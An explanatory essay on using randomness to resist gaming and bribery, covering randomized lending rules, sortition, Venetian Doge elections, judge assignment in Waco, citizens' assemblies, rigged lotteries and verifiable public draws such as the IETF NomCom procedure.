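Computer scientists call this problem strategic classification. Each applicant decides whether approval is worth what it would take to change the facts the rule uses. The usual approach is to choose the single rule that works best once applicants have responded, which is often a stricter one. Geary and Gouk (2025), in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, consider a lender that publishes several rules and the probability of each, then draws one for each applicant.

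Suppose that approval is worth £100 to an applicant who is unlikely to repay. The lender tosses a coin to choose between two rules, one based on savings and the other on employment history. The table shows what the applicant would do.

| Cost of faking one record | Cost of faking both | If the lender uses one known rule | If the lender tosses a coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| £110 | £220 | Does not fake | Does not fake |
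| £60 | £120 | Fakes it and gets the loan | Does not fake |
| £30 | £90 | Fakes it and gets the loan | Fakes one and gets the loan half the time |
| £30 | £60 | Fakes it and gets the loan | Fakes both and gets the loan |

In the second row, faking one record costs £60 but now gives only a 50% chance of approval, worth £50. Faking both costs more than the loan is worth. Geary and Gouk call this effect deterrence, and the one in the third row dilution. They also describe a third effect, settling, in which an applicant who already satisfies one of the rules, and so has a 50% chance of approval, won't pay £60 to raise it to 100%.

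Geary and Gouk prove that the best random mixture is never worse than the best single rule. This is almost true by definition, because a single rule is a mixture that gives one rule a probability of 100%. They also work out when an equal mixture of two rules is strictly better. Let *R*\* be the error rate of the best single rule after people have adapted to it. Let *E*₁ and *E*₂ be the amounts by which the two rules, used alone, do worse than that. Let Λ be twice the reduction in errors from mixing the two rules, compared with their average when used alone. The error rate of the mixture is then

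*R*\* + ½(*E*₁ + *E*₂ − Λ)

so the mixture wins exactly when Λ is larger than *E*₁ + *E*₂. Good rules to mix are therefore accurate ones that people would have to game in different ways. Two rules that both depend on the bank balance add nothing to each other.

They tested this on real data about house prices, consumer credit and card fraud, with simulated applicants who responded as well as possible to the published rules. On the card-fraud data, Λ was 0.332 and *E*₁ + *E*₂ was 0.072, so mixing reduced errors by about 13 percentage points. It reduced them by 8 and 15 points on the other two datasets. All three figures are for the cost of gaming at which mixing helped most. When that cost was very high, nobody gamed the rules, and when it was very low, everybody could satisfy both, so the mixture did no better than a single rule. Using more than two rules brought little further improvement.

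The first and last rows of the table show the same limits. A more capable opponent can usually fake records more easily, which moves it toward the last row. If AI tools can produce any document a rule might ask for with almost no effort, drawing the rule at random won't help, and the rules need to depend on something that is hard to fake.

### Secret rules and second attempts

Many institutions prefer to keep one fixed rule secret, which works for a while. In the card-fraud experiment, a secret fixed rule at first did as well as the published mixture or better. Geary and Gouk then let applicants share their results, with one report in twenty wrong. Within 100 reports, the applicants had largely worked out the rule, and it did worse than the mixture. Sharing results didn't help them against the mixture, because knowing the probabilities doesn't reveal which rule the next draw will choose.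 A secret rule is a particularly weak defense against an opponent that can submit thousands of test cases.

A random rule is weaker if people can reapply. In the second row of the table, an applicant who fakes one record and can apply three times has an 87.5% chance of approval, because each application gets a new draw. Faking then brings in £87.50 on average and costs £60, so it is profitable again. The lender can prevent this by drawing once for each person and keeping the result, if it can recognize people who reapply.

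The institution also has to conduct the draw honestly. If a lender announces a coin toss but always uses the cheaper rule, people will eventually learn that rule, so outsiders need a way to verify the draw.

### Vague incentives at work

Employers face a similar problem when they measure only part of a job. If a school pays teachers by their pupils' mathematics results, some will neglect reading. If it rewards both subjects equally, a teacher may concentrate on whichever is easier to improve.

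Florian Ederer, Richard Holden and Margaret Meyer studied employers who deliberately leave workers uncertain about which tasks will count toward their pay. Suppose a teacher has ten hours to divide between two subjects. At the end of term, the school will pick one subject at random and pay £100 for each hour the teacher spent on it. A teacher who spends all ten hours on one subject gets either £1,000 or nothing, while one who spends five on each gets £500 for certain. Both choices pay £500 on average, so a teacher who dislikes risk will split the hours evenly.

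The method works only on people who dislike risk. In the model of Ederer and colleagues, vague schemes produce more balanced effort than clear ones, but they expose workers to more risk for the same total effort, and the employer has to compensate them for it. Vagueness is most useful when the employer badly needs both tasks done and the worker has only a slight preference between them. It would do little against a large firm, or a program, that makes thousands of such choices and cares only about the average. By contrast, the lender's coin toss in the second row of the table deters even people who don't mind risk.

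### Treating like cases differently

Under a random rule, two applicants with identical records can get different answers. Many people will find this unfair. Geary and Gouk also acknowledge that mixing rules can harm honest applicants. Someone who deserves the loan but satisfies only one of the rules may be refused because of the draw.

They reply that a fixed rule also harms some applicants. The lender has to make it stricter to stop people from gaming it, and the stricter rule turns away some applicants who would have repaid, often those least able to spend money on improving their records. This is a fair point, but it doesn't fully answer the objection, because the strict rule at least gives the same answer to people with the same record.

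The lender can reduce the unfairness by drawing one rule for everyone who applies in the same round, so that two people with identical records in that round get the same answer. Applicants still have to prepare without knowing the rule, so they have the same incentive not to fake a record. The lender has to collect all the applications before it announces any results, or late applicants will find out which rule it drew. One drawback is that a whole round of honest applicants may face the rule that suits them worse.

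Random inspection raises the same objection in a milder form. Two factories may break the same rule in the same month, and only one may be inspected and fined. But the fined factory did break the rule, and the lottery only decided whether it was caught. A lender's lottery needs a stronger justification because it can refuse a loan to someone who did nothing wrong.

### Whether language models randomize

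AI models increasingly make choices that others would like to predict, but they are not naturally good at being unpredictable. Vidler and Walsh (2025) found that language models struggled to make evenly distributed random choices, even after adjustments to the setting that controls how varied their output is. A model that can run code can use it to generate random numbers instead, but it still has to recognize when it should randomize.

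*Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?* (Yang, 2025) tests whether language models play randomly when the random choice is made for them. In the game, each player has seven horses with speeds from 1 to 7. In each of seven rounds, both players choose a horse they haven't used yet, and the faster horse wins a point. Picking at random from the remaining horses guarantees an even result on average. Before each round, the software drew a random horse for each model, which the model could use or ignore. Five models played ten games against every other model and against themselves, under three sets of instructions.

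The two weaker models, Doubao 1.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 mini, mostly ignored the randomly chosen horse, even when the instructions explained that random play was the best strategy. Doubao kept playing its fastest horse early. The three stronger models, GPT-4.1, o4-mini and a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, followed the random choice much more often when the instructions recommended it. When the instructions told the story of Tian Ji, an ancient Chinese general who won a horse race by cleverly ordering his horses, even strong models sometimes tried to find a clever order instead of playing randomly. In one case, o4-mini correctly guessed that random play was best but abandoned that conclusion after further reasoning.

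The stronger models also stopped randomizing against weaker ones, whose habits they could exploit. This is sensible, since the safe strategy of randomizing wins nothing extra from a predictable opponent. But abandoning it leaves the model open to an opponent that pretends to be weak for a few rounds.

After losing repeatedly with fixed strategies, one player of an early version of the game realized that they needed randomness. They began using prime numbers to help pick horses, and broke even.

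Yang's test used only ten games per pair and measured only whether a model took the horse that the software offered, so a model that made its own random choice would look as if it had ignored the advice. All five models date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, and current ones may be much better at recognizing when to randomize. An institution that uses a model to choose whom to inspect can avoid relying on that ability by having the model set the probabilities and a separate random number generator make the draw.

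## Choosing decision-makers by lot

Sortition hides who will make a decision, much as Brazil's audit lottery hides which mayors will be inspected, so no one can know in advance whom to befriend, bribe or persuade. Being good at winning elections or knowing the right official also doesn't improve a person's chance of being drawn.

Athens in the fourth century BC filled most of its offices by lot. Citizens drew lots for about 600 posts and for the 500 seats on the Council, which prepared business for the citizens' assembly. They elected only about 100 officials, mainly military commanders. Most officials served for a year and had to account for their conduct when they left.

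The Athenians also changed when they assigned jurors to courts, probably because of bribery. They picked 6,000 jurors a year, and in the fifth century each juror seems to have stayed with the same court all year, which gave a rich defendant time to find out whom to pay. The politician Anytus, who later helped to prosecute Socrates, was supposedly the first to bribe a jury, in 409 BC. By the middle of the fourth century, jurors drew lots for their court on the morning of a trial and voted in secret the same day.

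### Before and after the draw

To control a known legislature of 100 people, a briber needs to buy 51 of them. Suppose instead that a panel of 15, drawn from a million people, decides by majority vote. Before the draw, the briber doesn't know who will be on the panel. If the briber has bought a share *q* of the population, the chance of controlling at least eight members is

Σ C(15, *k*) *q*ᵏ(1 − *q*)¹⁵⁻ᵏ, summed over *k* from 8 to 15

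where C(15, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people from 15.

| People bought before the draw | Chance of controlling the panel |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.003% |
| 200,000 | 0.4% |
| 300,000 | 5% |
| 400,000 | 21% |
| 500,000 | 50% |
| 600,000 | 79% |

Before the draw, a briber has to buy about half the population to make a majority on the panel likely, but after it, eight people are enough. If everyone's price is £10,000, control costs £5 billion before the draw and £80,000 after it. Controlling the legislature would cost £510,000, so the panel is cheaper to control once its members are known. Protecting the panel after the draw therefore matters as much as the draw itself.

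A larger panel makes bribery harder to carry out and to hide. A briber needs 51 members of a panel of 101, and if each person approached has a 10% chance of reporting the bribe, the chance that nobody does is 0.5% with 51 people, compared with 43% with eight. A secret ballot makes a vote less worth buying, since the buyer can't check how the member voted. The organizers can also keep the names secret or hold the vote soon after the draw. A long wait before the vote helps lawful persuaders too, such as a lobbyist or an AI system that can talk to each member at length, because they have only eight people to win over on a small panel.

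Requiring more votes to pass a proposal lets a briber block it by buying fewer members. If a proposal needs 12 of the 15 votes, a briber has to buy 12 members to pass it but only four to block it. Where a jury must be unanimous, one juror can prevent a conviction. In 1987 the New York mafia boss John Gotti won an acquittal after a juror, George Pape, had sold his vote for $60,000. Pape approached Gotti's associates through a friend, so keeping the jurors' names secret would not have stopped him.

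### The ten rounds of Venice

From 1268 until 1797, Venice chose its head of state, the Doge, by a mixture of lots and votes. According to *Electing the Doge of Venice* (Mowbray and Gollmann, 2007), the procedure began with the Great Council, which had about 480 members from the ruling families in 1268. Lots reduced the council to 30 and then to nine. The nine elected 40, and lots reduced them to 12. The 12 elected 25, and lots reduced them to nine. The nine elected 45, and lots reduced them to 11. The 11 elected 41, who chose the Doge. Each vote needed a large majority, such as seven of nine or nine of 12, except the last, which needed 25 of 41.

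One draw followed by one vote would have been enough to hide the final electors from a briber. Mowbray and Gollmann calculated what the other rounds added, assuming two factions whose members always vote together. The table shows the result of their formula for a large council and compares it with two simpler methods.

| Share of voters in a faction | Chance of winning by majority vote | Chance under the Venetian rules | Chance if one ballot is drawn at random |
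|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 1% | 10% |
| 30% | 0% | 19% | 30% |
| 40% | 0% | 33% | 40% |
| 60% | 100% | 67% | 60% |
| 77% | 100% | 90% | 77% |
| 90% | 100% | 99% | 90% |

Which method resists bribery best depends on how much the briber can afford. Under majority vote, a briber wastes money by buying 40% of the council but is guaranteed to win with 51%. Under the Venetian rules, a 90% chance of winning required control of about 77% of the council. A small faction could still win occasionally, and one with 29% of the council was more likely than not to reach a round in which the majority had to negotiate with it.

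Each extra pair of rounds raised a minority's chances by less than the pair before. Mowbray and Gollmann describe a simpler procedure with very similar properties and suggest that the original's complexity may have been partly for show.

The Venetians also isolated the electors after the draw, among other measures against fraud and bribes (Molinari 2020, *How the Republic of Venice chose its Doge*).

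The lots could favor only people already in the Great Council. Of the 75 Doges chosen under these rules, 70 came from families that had a seat there in 1297. Genoa's experience shows that adding lots to a system doesn't make it neutral. In 1528 the city reorganized its nobility into 28 groups and combined nominations, votes and lots to give them equal representation. Molinari simulated the procedure in *Much ado about nothing* and found it heavily biased.

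### Drawing one ballot

Francesco Foscari was an outsider in the 1423 election for Doge. He received 17 of the 41 votes in the ninth ballot of the last round and won with 26 in the tenth. His supporters had allegedly voted in earlier ballots for a candidate nobody wanted, which drew other electors toward Foscari as the lesser evil, and then switched to him.

Most voting rules reward this kind of strategy. Suppose 45 voters want A, 35 want B and 20 want C, and C's supporters prefer B to A. If the option with the most votes wins and everyone votes for their favorite, A wins with 45. But if C's supporters vote for B, B wins with 55, so they do better by misstating their favorite.

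Now suppose that everyone names a favorite and the organizer draws one ballot to decide the result. If one of C's supporters votes for B, that vote matters only if the organizer draws it, and in that case the voter would rather have written C. Voting honestly is therefore always best.

In 1977 the philosopher Allan Gibbard proved that, with three or more options, drawing a voter at random and adopting their favorite is essentially the only rule that meets two conditions. No voter can ever gain by misstating their preferences, and the rule never picks an option that every voter likes less than some other option. Any such rule gives each voter a fixed chance of being the one whose favorite wins. These chances can be unequal, and one particular voter may decide every time, but a rule that treats voters equally gives everyone the same chance.

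Without the second condition, other honest rules exist. For example, the organizer could draw two options at random and hold a majority vote between them. Nobody has a reason to lie when choosing between two options. But if everyone prefers A and the draw produces B and C, the vote will choose an option everyone likes less than A. The theorem needs at least three options because, with only two, an ordinary majority vote already gives nobody a reason to lie.

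Drawing one ballot to decide an election can leave every voter much worse off on average than a compromise would. Suppose half the voters value A at 100, C at 90 and B at nothing, and the other half value B at 100, C at 90 and A at nothing. C is nobody's favorite, so the draw always picks A or B. Each voter gets 50 on average, although C would have given everyone 90. Extreme options also win sometimes. An option with 1% support wins 1% of the time, so it has a 63% chance of winning at least once in 100 elections.

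Gibbard's result covers voters who misstate their preferences, but not attempts to bribe or persuade them. Buying 1% of the votes gives a 1% chance of victory when one randomly drawn ballot decides the outcome, but usually has no effect under majority vote.

### Bad reasons and good ones

Stone's "sanitizing effect" comes from what the political theorist Oliver Dowlen calls the "blind break", the moment of the draw, when no human reasoning affects the outcome. *The Blind Break and the Invisible Hand, Part 1* (2013), a critical commentary on Stone and Dowlen, summarizes both as arguing that sortition's main value is to protect politics from factions and corruption.

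The main objection to the blind break is that it shuts out good reasons as well as bad ones. A city that draws its chief engineer by lot from the whole population will almost certainly get someone who can't do the job. According to a review of Stone's book *The Luck of the Draw*, he thinks a lottery is appropriate when the bad reasons it prevents outweigh the good ones it keeps out. Vermeule (2011), reviewing the same book, found such principles too abstract and the variety of actual lotteries more interesting. Stone's principle doesn't show how to weigh the reasons in a particular case, but it fits the Athenian practice of electing generals and choosing jurors by lot.

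The number of people drawn also matters. If 30% of the population would do a job badly, drawing one official gives the city a 30% chance of a bad one. With a panel of 15, the chance that most members are bad falls to about 5%, as long as they don't all make the same mistakes. Dowlen accepts the occasional unworthy official as better than the deep divisions that voting produces, according to Democratic Audit's *Heads or Tails*. In *The Lottery as a Democratic Institution*, Delannoi, Dowlen and Stone argue that random selection contributes most when it chooses impartial guardians of a democratic system, a role that requires honesty more than rare skills.

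Sortition also removes the prospect of re-election, which frees officials to ignore donors but also to ignore voters.

### Choosing a judge in Waco

American federal courts usually assign civil cases by random draw, but many draw only among the judges in the division where the plaintiff files. If a division has one judge, a plaintiff who files there knows who will hear the case. In September 2018 Alan Albright, a former patent lawyer, became the only district judge in Waco, Texas, and publicly encouraged patent owners to bring their cases to him.

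Before Albright arrived, the Western District of Texas, which includes Waco, received fewer than six patent cases a month. By 2021–22 it received about 76 a month, more than a quarter of the national total (Ganglmair, Helmers and Love, *Do Judicial Assignments Matter?*, 2024). Albright scheduled trials for about 18 months after a case began. The Patent Office takes about as long to review a patent's validity, and it often declined to do so when a trial would come first. A patent owner who sued in Waco could therefore avoid a review that might have cancelled the patent.

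On 25 July 2022 the district's chief judge ordered that new patent cases filed in Waco be assigned at random among 12 judges. Ganglmair and colleagues compared the district with other courts and estimate that the order cut new filings by 71%, from about 76 a month to 22. Albright's share of new filings fell from 100% to 11%. If having Albright instead of an ordinary judge was worth $100,000 to a plaintiff, the chance of getting him by filing in Waco was worth only about $11,000 after the order.

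These figures leave out cases related to ones a judge already had, because the court did not assign those at random. With them included, Albright still received nearly half of Waco's new patent cases in the first seven months, according to Goodwin's *The Impact of New Patent Litigation Assignments* (2023). The exception for related cases does make it harder to get a preferred judge by filing repeatedly. Without it, a plaintiff with an 11% chance of drawing Albright in each case could file ten similar cases, have a 69% chance of getting him at least once, and drop the rest. With it, the first draw determines who hears later cases on the same patent, much as a lender can stop repeat applicants by drawing once for each person. But plaintiffs who already had a patent case with Albright kept their preferred judge.

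Ganglmair and colleagues found no clear sign that the missing cases had moved to other courts by October 2023. Most plaintiffs who left seem to have stopped suing, which suggests that many had valuable but weak patents. A technology industry association helped fund the study, and its members would probably welcome that conclusion. But the fall in filings is too large and sudden to dismiss.

The longer record is less encouraging. New patent cases in the neighboring Eastern District of Texas reached 1,245 in 2025, nearly double the number two years earlier, according to the law firm Finnegan. Bloomberg Law's *Patent Cases Clog Texas Federal Court as Certainty Search Shifts* (2026) attributes the increase to plaintiffs leaving Waco. Patent cases also rose 12% nationwide in 2025, so not all of the increase came from Waco. One Eastern District judge, Rodney Gilstrap, heard 19% of all new American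 patent cases that year, as ip fray's *Judge Alan D. Albright* (2026) reports.

The Western District's share of US patent cases recovered to 11.5% in 2025, according to Unified Patents' *Patent Dispute Report*. ip fray reports that David Counts, a judge in its Midland-Odessa division, heard 5% of all new US patent cases. If the two counts are comparable, he handled more than two fifths of the district's patent cases. The 2022 order covered only cases filed in Waco, so plaintiffs could still try to choose a judge by filing in another division. Albright left the bench in August 2026.

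Random assignment also gives up expertise. Albright knew patent law well, while a random draw sends complicated patent cases to judges who rarely see them. The federal courts have long preferred judges to remain generalists, partly so that nobody can match a case to a judge.

### Random assignment for political cases

Plaintiffs challenging government policies have also chosen their judges. Amarillo, Texas, for example, had only one judge, Matthew Kacsmaryk, whose rulings included one suspending approval of the abortion pill mifepristone. In March 2024 the Judicial Conference, the federal courts' policy-making body, adopted a policy of assigning judges at random from the whole district in civil cases that seek to block or compel state or federal action. U.S. Courts' *Conference Acts to Promote Random Case Assignment* (2024) explains that other cases can still go to a division's only judge.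 The Northern District of Texas, which includes Amarillo, declined to follow the policy, according to The Texas Tribune's *With an eye on Amarillo courthouse* (2024).

District-wide draws are workable. *Submission of a Proposal to Adopt a Rule to Increase the Randomness* (Shanor, 2023) lists districts that already used them for some or all civil cases. The drawback is that people in rural areas may get a judge who sits far away and doesn't know their community.

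In July 2026 Senator Eric Schmitt introduced the *BOASBERG Act* (2026), a bill to require random assignment of all civil cases. It would forbid judges to decline cases assigned to them and would keep the name of the judge on call for emergencies secret. But it would let a district assign the cases filed in a division to "1 or more judges", so a plaintiff could still pick a judge by filing in a division whose cases all go to that judge. Court observers doubted that the bill would make much difference, according to Law360's *GOP Bill To Curb Judge Shopping May Have Limited Effect*.

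### Citizens' assemblies

Governments now use sortition mainly for citizens' assemblies, temporary groups that hear evidence and recommend policies. Organizers invite people at random and then hold a stratified draw among those who accept, reserving places so that the assembly matches the population by age, sex, region, education and sometimes opinion. Climate Assembly UK sent letters to 30,000 households in 2019 and drew 110 members from about 1,700 volunteers.

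Because most people decline the invitation, a small organized group can gain more than its share of places. Suppose 1% of the people invited belong to a campaign whose members accept 60% of the time, while everyone else accepts 5% of the time. Of 30,000 invitations, 300 go to campaigners, and 180 of them accept, along with 1,485 other people. The campaign makes up about 11% of the volunteers and can expect about 12 of the 110 places. The organizers can correct for this only if they ask about the relevant opinions and people answer honestly.

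Stratification also gives people a reason to lie. Suppose graduates make up 30% of the population but 60% of 1,700 volunteers. The organizers then draw 33 graduates from 1,020 and 77 other people from 680. A graduate has about a 3% chance of a place, but one who claims to have no degree has about an 11% chance. The organizers can prevent this by checking volunteers' claims, but that adds paperwork and might discourage some volunteers.

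Evidence on the competence of people chosen by lot is better for juries than for assemblies. In the 1950s the researchers Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel asked American judges how they would have decided 3,576 criminal trials. The judges agreed with the jury in about 78% of the trials, and when they disagreed, the jury was usually more lenient. This agreement suggests that juries mostly follow the evidence, though it doesn't prove that either the judges or the juries were right.

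In Ireland, 64% of the members of a citizens' assembly voted in 2017 to allow abortion without restriction as to reason, and in a 2018 referendum 66% of voters chose to remove the constitutional ban. The similar results are evidence that the assembly was representative, but they reveal little about how well it reasoned. Comparisons between bodies chosen by lot and elected bodies that decide the same question are rare.

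Assemblies cost a lot per member but little compared with the policies they discuss. Climate Assembly UK cost about £520,000, or roughly £4,700 per member. France's climate convention of 2019–20 had 150 members and a budget of €5.4 million, or €36,000 per member.

Outsiders can influence an assembly without bribing anyone, because a draw picks only the members, and someone still has to choose the question, the expert witnesses and the people who run the discussions. Two charitable foundations paid most of the cost of Climate Assembly UK, and one of them also funds climate campaigns. This gave critics a reason to doubt the result, though it doesn't show that the money changed it. The draw itself went wrong in the Irish assembly, whose organizers removed seven replacement members in 2018 after learning that a recruiter had found them through personal contacts.

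In *Sortition, Rotation, and Mandate*, Owen and Smith (2018) doubt that a permanent legislative chamber chosen by lot would achieve political equality or good deliberation. They favor replacing members often and giving them limited tasks. Frequent replacement also gives lobbyists less time with each member.

A lobbyist can also wait until the assembly has finished. Companies could not have known in advance who the French convention's 150 members would be, but they knew which ministers to contact. Although President Macron had promised to pass on the convention's proposals unfiltered, ministers and parliament weakened or dropped many of them.

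## Making a draw that nobody can predict or rig

A lottery stops being a defense if one participant can learn the result in advance or change it. An official who knows next month's audit draw can sell the warning, and a reseller who can steer a ticket draw can win without opening many accounts. When a capable opponent has a stake in a draw, nobody should be able to predict the result before entries close, nobody should be able to steer it, and anyone should be able to check it afterwards. A draw can meet one of these conditions and fail another. For example, outsiders can't check a coin toss held in private, even if it is perfectly random, and anyone can predict a draw that picks names by the digits of pi, even though it is easy to check.

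### Capsules in a bowl

On 1 December 1969 the US government drew birthdays to decide the order in which it would draft young men during the Vietnam War. It put each of the 366 possible birthdays in its own capsule. *Randomization and Social Affairs* (Fienberg, 1971) quotes an account of the preparations. Officials put the January capsules in a wooden box, added February's, mixed the two groups with a cardboard divider, and continued month by month. January's capsules were therefore mixed 11 times and December's only once. The officials then poured all the capsules into a deep bowl without stirring them, and the people drawing mostly took capsules from the top.

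A fair draw would give each month an average number of about 183.5. The Harvard Crimson (1969) reported averages of 225.8 for March and 121.5 for December, so men born in December were much more likely to be called early. Starr (1997), in *Nonrandom Risk*, counts 109 dates from the second half of the year among the first 183 drawn, compared with about 92 expected in a fair draw. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in 2,000 draws.

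Nobody could exploit this flaw, because people don't choose their birthdays. In a draw where people can choose their place on the list, someone who knew how the officials had loaded the box would have had an advantage. The government also had a warning from the 1940 draft lottery, in which officials poured numbered capsules into the bowl in lots of about a hundred, and no number between 300 and 600 came up in the first 2,400 draws. In the draw after the 1969 lottery, officials took dates from one drum and order numbers from another. Starr tested the results and found no sign of bias.

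### An insider at the lottery

A computer can avoid the mixing problem, but its programmer can create a worse one by hiding code that makes the draw predictable. Eddie Tipton was security director at the Multi-State Lottery Association, which served American state lotteries. According to Sophos' *Forensics uncover how brothers rigged the lottery* (2016), extra code in the drawing software replaced the random numbers with the output of a formula that Tipton could predict. The code did this on only three days of the year, and only if the draw fell on one of two weekdays and after a certain time. Six prizes linked to Tipton came from draws on 23 November or 29 December between 2005 and 2011.

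Auditors had approved the software, but the file on the machine was not the one they had checked. Testing the machine's output would probably have missed the fraud too, since the numbers were random on almost every day. Investigators eventually re-ran the formula and got the same winning numbers, according to Fox News' *Lottery insider's brother arrested in $16.5M jackpot rigging scandal*.

In 2017 a judge sentenced Tipton to up to 25 years in prison and ordered him to repay more than $2 million, as FOX6's *Iowa computer programmer gets 25 years for lottery scam* reports. Iowa's Supreme Court had overturned an earlier conviction over a $16.5 million jackpot because of delays in the case (Fox Business' *Court says Iowa lottery rigging investigation took too long*). Players could not check the draws themselves because the results did not depend on information outside the lottery's control.

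### A number that does not exist yet

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, uses such a method. Every year it draws ten volunteers to be the voting members of its nominating committee, which picks candidates for the IETF's leadership. The rules require an equal chance for every eligible volunteer, a result that nobody can influence, and a draw based on data that nobody can know until the day it takes place. Eastlake (2004), in *Publicly Verifiable Nominations Committee (NomCom) Random Selection*, describes a procedure that meets these rules.

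In 2026 the committee's chair published a final, numbered list of 168 volunteers. On 8 July the chair named four public lotteries, in the United States, Europe, Western Australia and New Zealand, that would be drawn over the next few days (IETF's *NomCom 2026-2027 Volunteer Selection Process* (2026)). After that, the chair could make no choice that affected who came out first.

After the last lottery, anyone could work out the result:

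1. Sort each lottery's numbers from smallest to largest, because different websites list them in different orders, and join them into one string of text.
2. Add a counter, starting at zero, and put the text through a hash function. This is a formula that turns any text into a large number that looks random but is always the same for the same text.
3. Divide that number by 168. The remainder plus one is the position of the first person chosen.
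4. Raise the counter by one, hash again, divide by 167 to choose from the remaining names, and continue until there are enough people.

The first remainder in 2026 was 20, so the 21st person on the list, Luis Contreras of Telefónica, got the first seat, according to IETF's *NomCom 2026-2027 Confirmed 10/10 Volunteers* (2026). It took 13 picks to fill the ten seats, because no more than two members may have the same employer. Five of the 13 worked for Huawei, so the chair skipped the last three. The cap stops a company from gaining more than two seats by sending many volunteers. An identity check would not have done that here, since all five were real people.

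Eastlake reports that the same method was used to choose the characters that mark internet addresses written in non-Latin alphabets. Nobody could predict the characters, so nobody could register valuable names that began with them in advance.

Eastlake recommends lotteries over share prices, because stock splits, trading suspensions and rounding have caused disputes about which figure to use. Three or four sources are enough, since each extra one might be late or cancelled. The last source should contain a lot of randomness and be very hard to influence. Someone who could choose the result of the New Zealand lottery, the last of the four sources in 2026, could use a computer to try all of its roughly 18.6 million combinations of seven numbers between 1 and 40. Ignoring the cap on employers, they could expect to find four or five that gave seats to any five chosen volunteers, which is half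 the committee.

Eastlake argues that anyone who rigged a public lottery would do it to win the prize. This fits Tipton's behavior. The argument is reasonable for choosing an unpaid committee, but it would be weaker for a draw worth more than the jackpot.

### Who controls the list

A draw that uses a perfectly random number can still be rigged if somebody can change the list after seeing the number. If the 2026 list had contained 169 names, the same lottery results would have picked the 39th person first instead of the 21st, and with 167 names, the 45th. An organizer who could decide afterwards whether to admit each of ten doubtful applicants could compare many versions of the list and choose the one they preferred. This would raise a friend's chance of a seat from about 6% in a fair draw to roughly 50% to 90%, depending on where the friend's name stood among the doubtful ones. Adding false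 identities would work the same way.

Eastlake's solution is to leave doubtful names on the list and skip them if they are drawn, so that each one affects only one seat. Anyone who reports after the deadline that their name is missing is too late. In 2025, after complaints, the chair changed the lottery dates so that every draw came after the period for disputing the list (IETF's *NomCom 2025-2026 Volunteer Selection Process* (2025)). The chair also promised to choose new lotteries if a valid complaint about a missing name arrived after the first numbers were published, according to IETF's *NomCom 2025-2026 Announcement of Eligible Volunteers* (2025).

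People who win seats can also influence the result if the full order is public, because a winner can decline to pass the seat to the next person in line. In a draft revision of the procedure, Eastlake (2024) proposes that the administrator fix a secret number before naming the lotteries and use values calculated from it to reshuffle the remaining names whenever someone declines. He notes that people disagree about whether such influence is a problem. The 2026 draw still used the 2004 method.

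### Committing to secret numbers

An online game or a blockchain may need a new random number every few seconds, which is too often to wait for a national lottery, but its participants can produce one together. Each participant picks a secret number and publishes its hash, which commits them to the number without revealing it. When all the hashes are public, everyone reveals their number, and anyone can check that it matches its hash. The result is the last few digits of the sum of the numbers. If even one participant chose at random and kept the number secret, nobody could have predicted the result when they committed. The secret numbers have to be long, or an opponent could hash every possibility and find the match.

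With this method, the last participant to reveal can work out the result before anyone else and, if they don't like it, withhold their number and pretend that their computer has crashed. If the rules then leave out the missing number or start again, the cheat gets a second chance, which raises a 10% chance of winning to 19%. A cheat who controls the last five participants can choose from 32 combinations of revealing and staying silent, and the chance that at least one of them wins is about 97%.

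A deposit that is lost by anyone who stays silent deters people from staying silent to get a second try. If the prize is worth £10,000 and a second try has a 10% chance of winning it, the deposit has to be more than £1,000. But honest people whose connection fails lose their deposit too.

The blockchain Ethereum uses a similar method to choose who proposes each block, or batch of transactions. A participant can hold back a contribution only by skipping a block and losing the income from it. Alpturer and Weinberg (2024), in *Optimal RANDAO Manipulation in Ethereum*, calculate that someone with 20% of the money staked on the network could propose at most 20.68% of the blocks by cheating this way. The gain is small because skipping is expensive, but it would grow if one particular block were unusually valuable.

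Another remedy is to put the sum through a calculation that takes, say, an hour and can't be split among many computers. The last participant then has to decide whether to reveal their number before learning the result. This works only if nobody has a much faster machine, which is a risky assumption in a draw meant to protect people from faster opponents.

### Public randomness services

A randomness service publishes random numbers at regular times for anyone to use. The US standards agency NIST runs one that produces a new number every minute. The service is convenient, but users have to trust that nobody at the agency sees the numbers early, much as lottery players had to trust Tipton's employer.

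Since 2019, the League of Entropy, a group of universities, companies and other organizations, has run a joint service that generates random numbers. Each member holds one share of a secret key that nobody has in full. In each round, members use their shares to sign the round number, and enough of these partial signatures combine into one complete signature. The hash of that signature is the random number.

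Suppose there are 21 members and any 11 can complete a signature. Ten dishonest members can't calculate the number early, and they can't block it, because the other 11 can finish without them. Each round has only one valid signature, so the result is the same no matter who contributes or goes last. Anyone can check the signature with a public key. But 11 dishonest members could secretly calculate every future number, and the published numbers would look normal. The members therefore need to be organizations unlikely to conspire with one another.

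Someone who could work out the secret key from the public one could also predict every future number, though they couldn't change any. In early December 2026, The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* that unpublished discoveries about cryptography now in use had led US officials to urge a faster move to newer methods, though they saw no immediate and widespread threat. Outsiders can't yet tell whether the discoveries affect the kind of signature the League uses. In the meantime, an organizer can combine the service's number with the result of a physical lottery held after entries close, so an attacker would have to predict both.

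### Who orders the batch

Controlling a batch of transactions can be as valuable as controlling a list of names. On Ethereum, pending transactions are usually visible to everyone. Every 12 seconds, a specialist called a block builder decides which of them go into the next block and in what order. A frequent batch auction gives every trade in a batch the same price, but the trades in an Ethereum block happen one after another, and each one moves the price for the next. Aldridge points out that the builder can see the other trades before adding its own.

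Many blockchain exchanges replace the order book with a program that holds a pool of two assets and sets the price so that the product of the two amounts stays constant. Suppose a pool with no fees holds 1,000 tokens and $1,000,000. A customer who spends $10,000 should get about 9.90 tokens. But if the builder first spends $50,000 on tokens, the price rises and the customer gets only 8.98. The builder then sells its tokens back to the pool and makes about $934, almost without risk, because it decides the order of all three trades. This is called a sandwich attack. A customer can limit the loss by setting a minimum number of tokens to accept.

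In an older count cited in *How Much Screening Buys a Second?* (Adadurov, Airapetian and colleagues, 2026), Qin and colleagues found $540 million of profit from choosing or exploiting the order of transactions over 32 months. Of this, $277 million came from exploiting price differences between blockchain exchanges. *Measuring CEX-DEX Extracted Value and Searcher Profitability* (Wu and colleagues, 2025) estimates that 19 trading operations made $233.8 million between August 2023 and March 2025 by trading between blockchain exchanges and ordinary ones. Three of them made about three quarters of it. The Qin and Wu studies count different kinds of trade, so they don't show whether the total has grown or shrunk.

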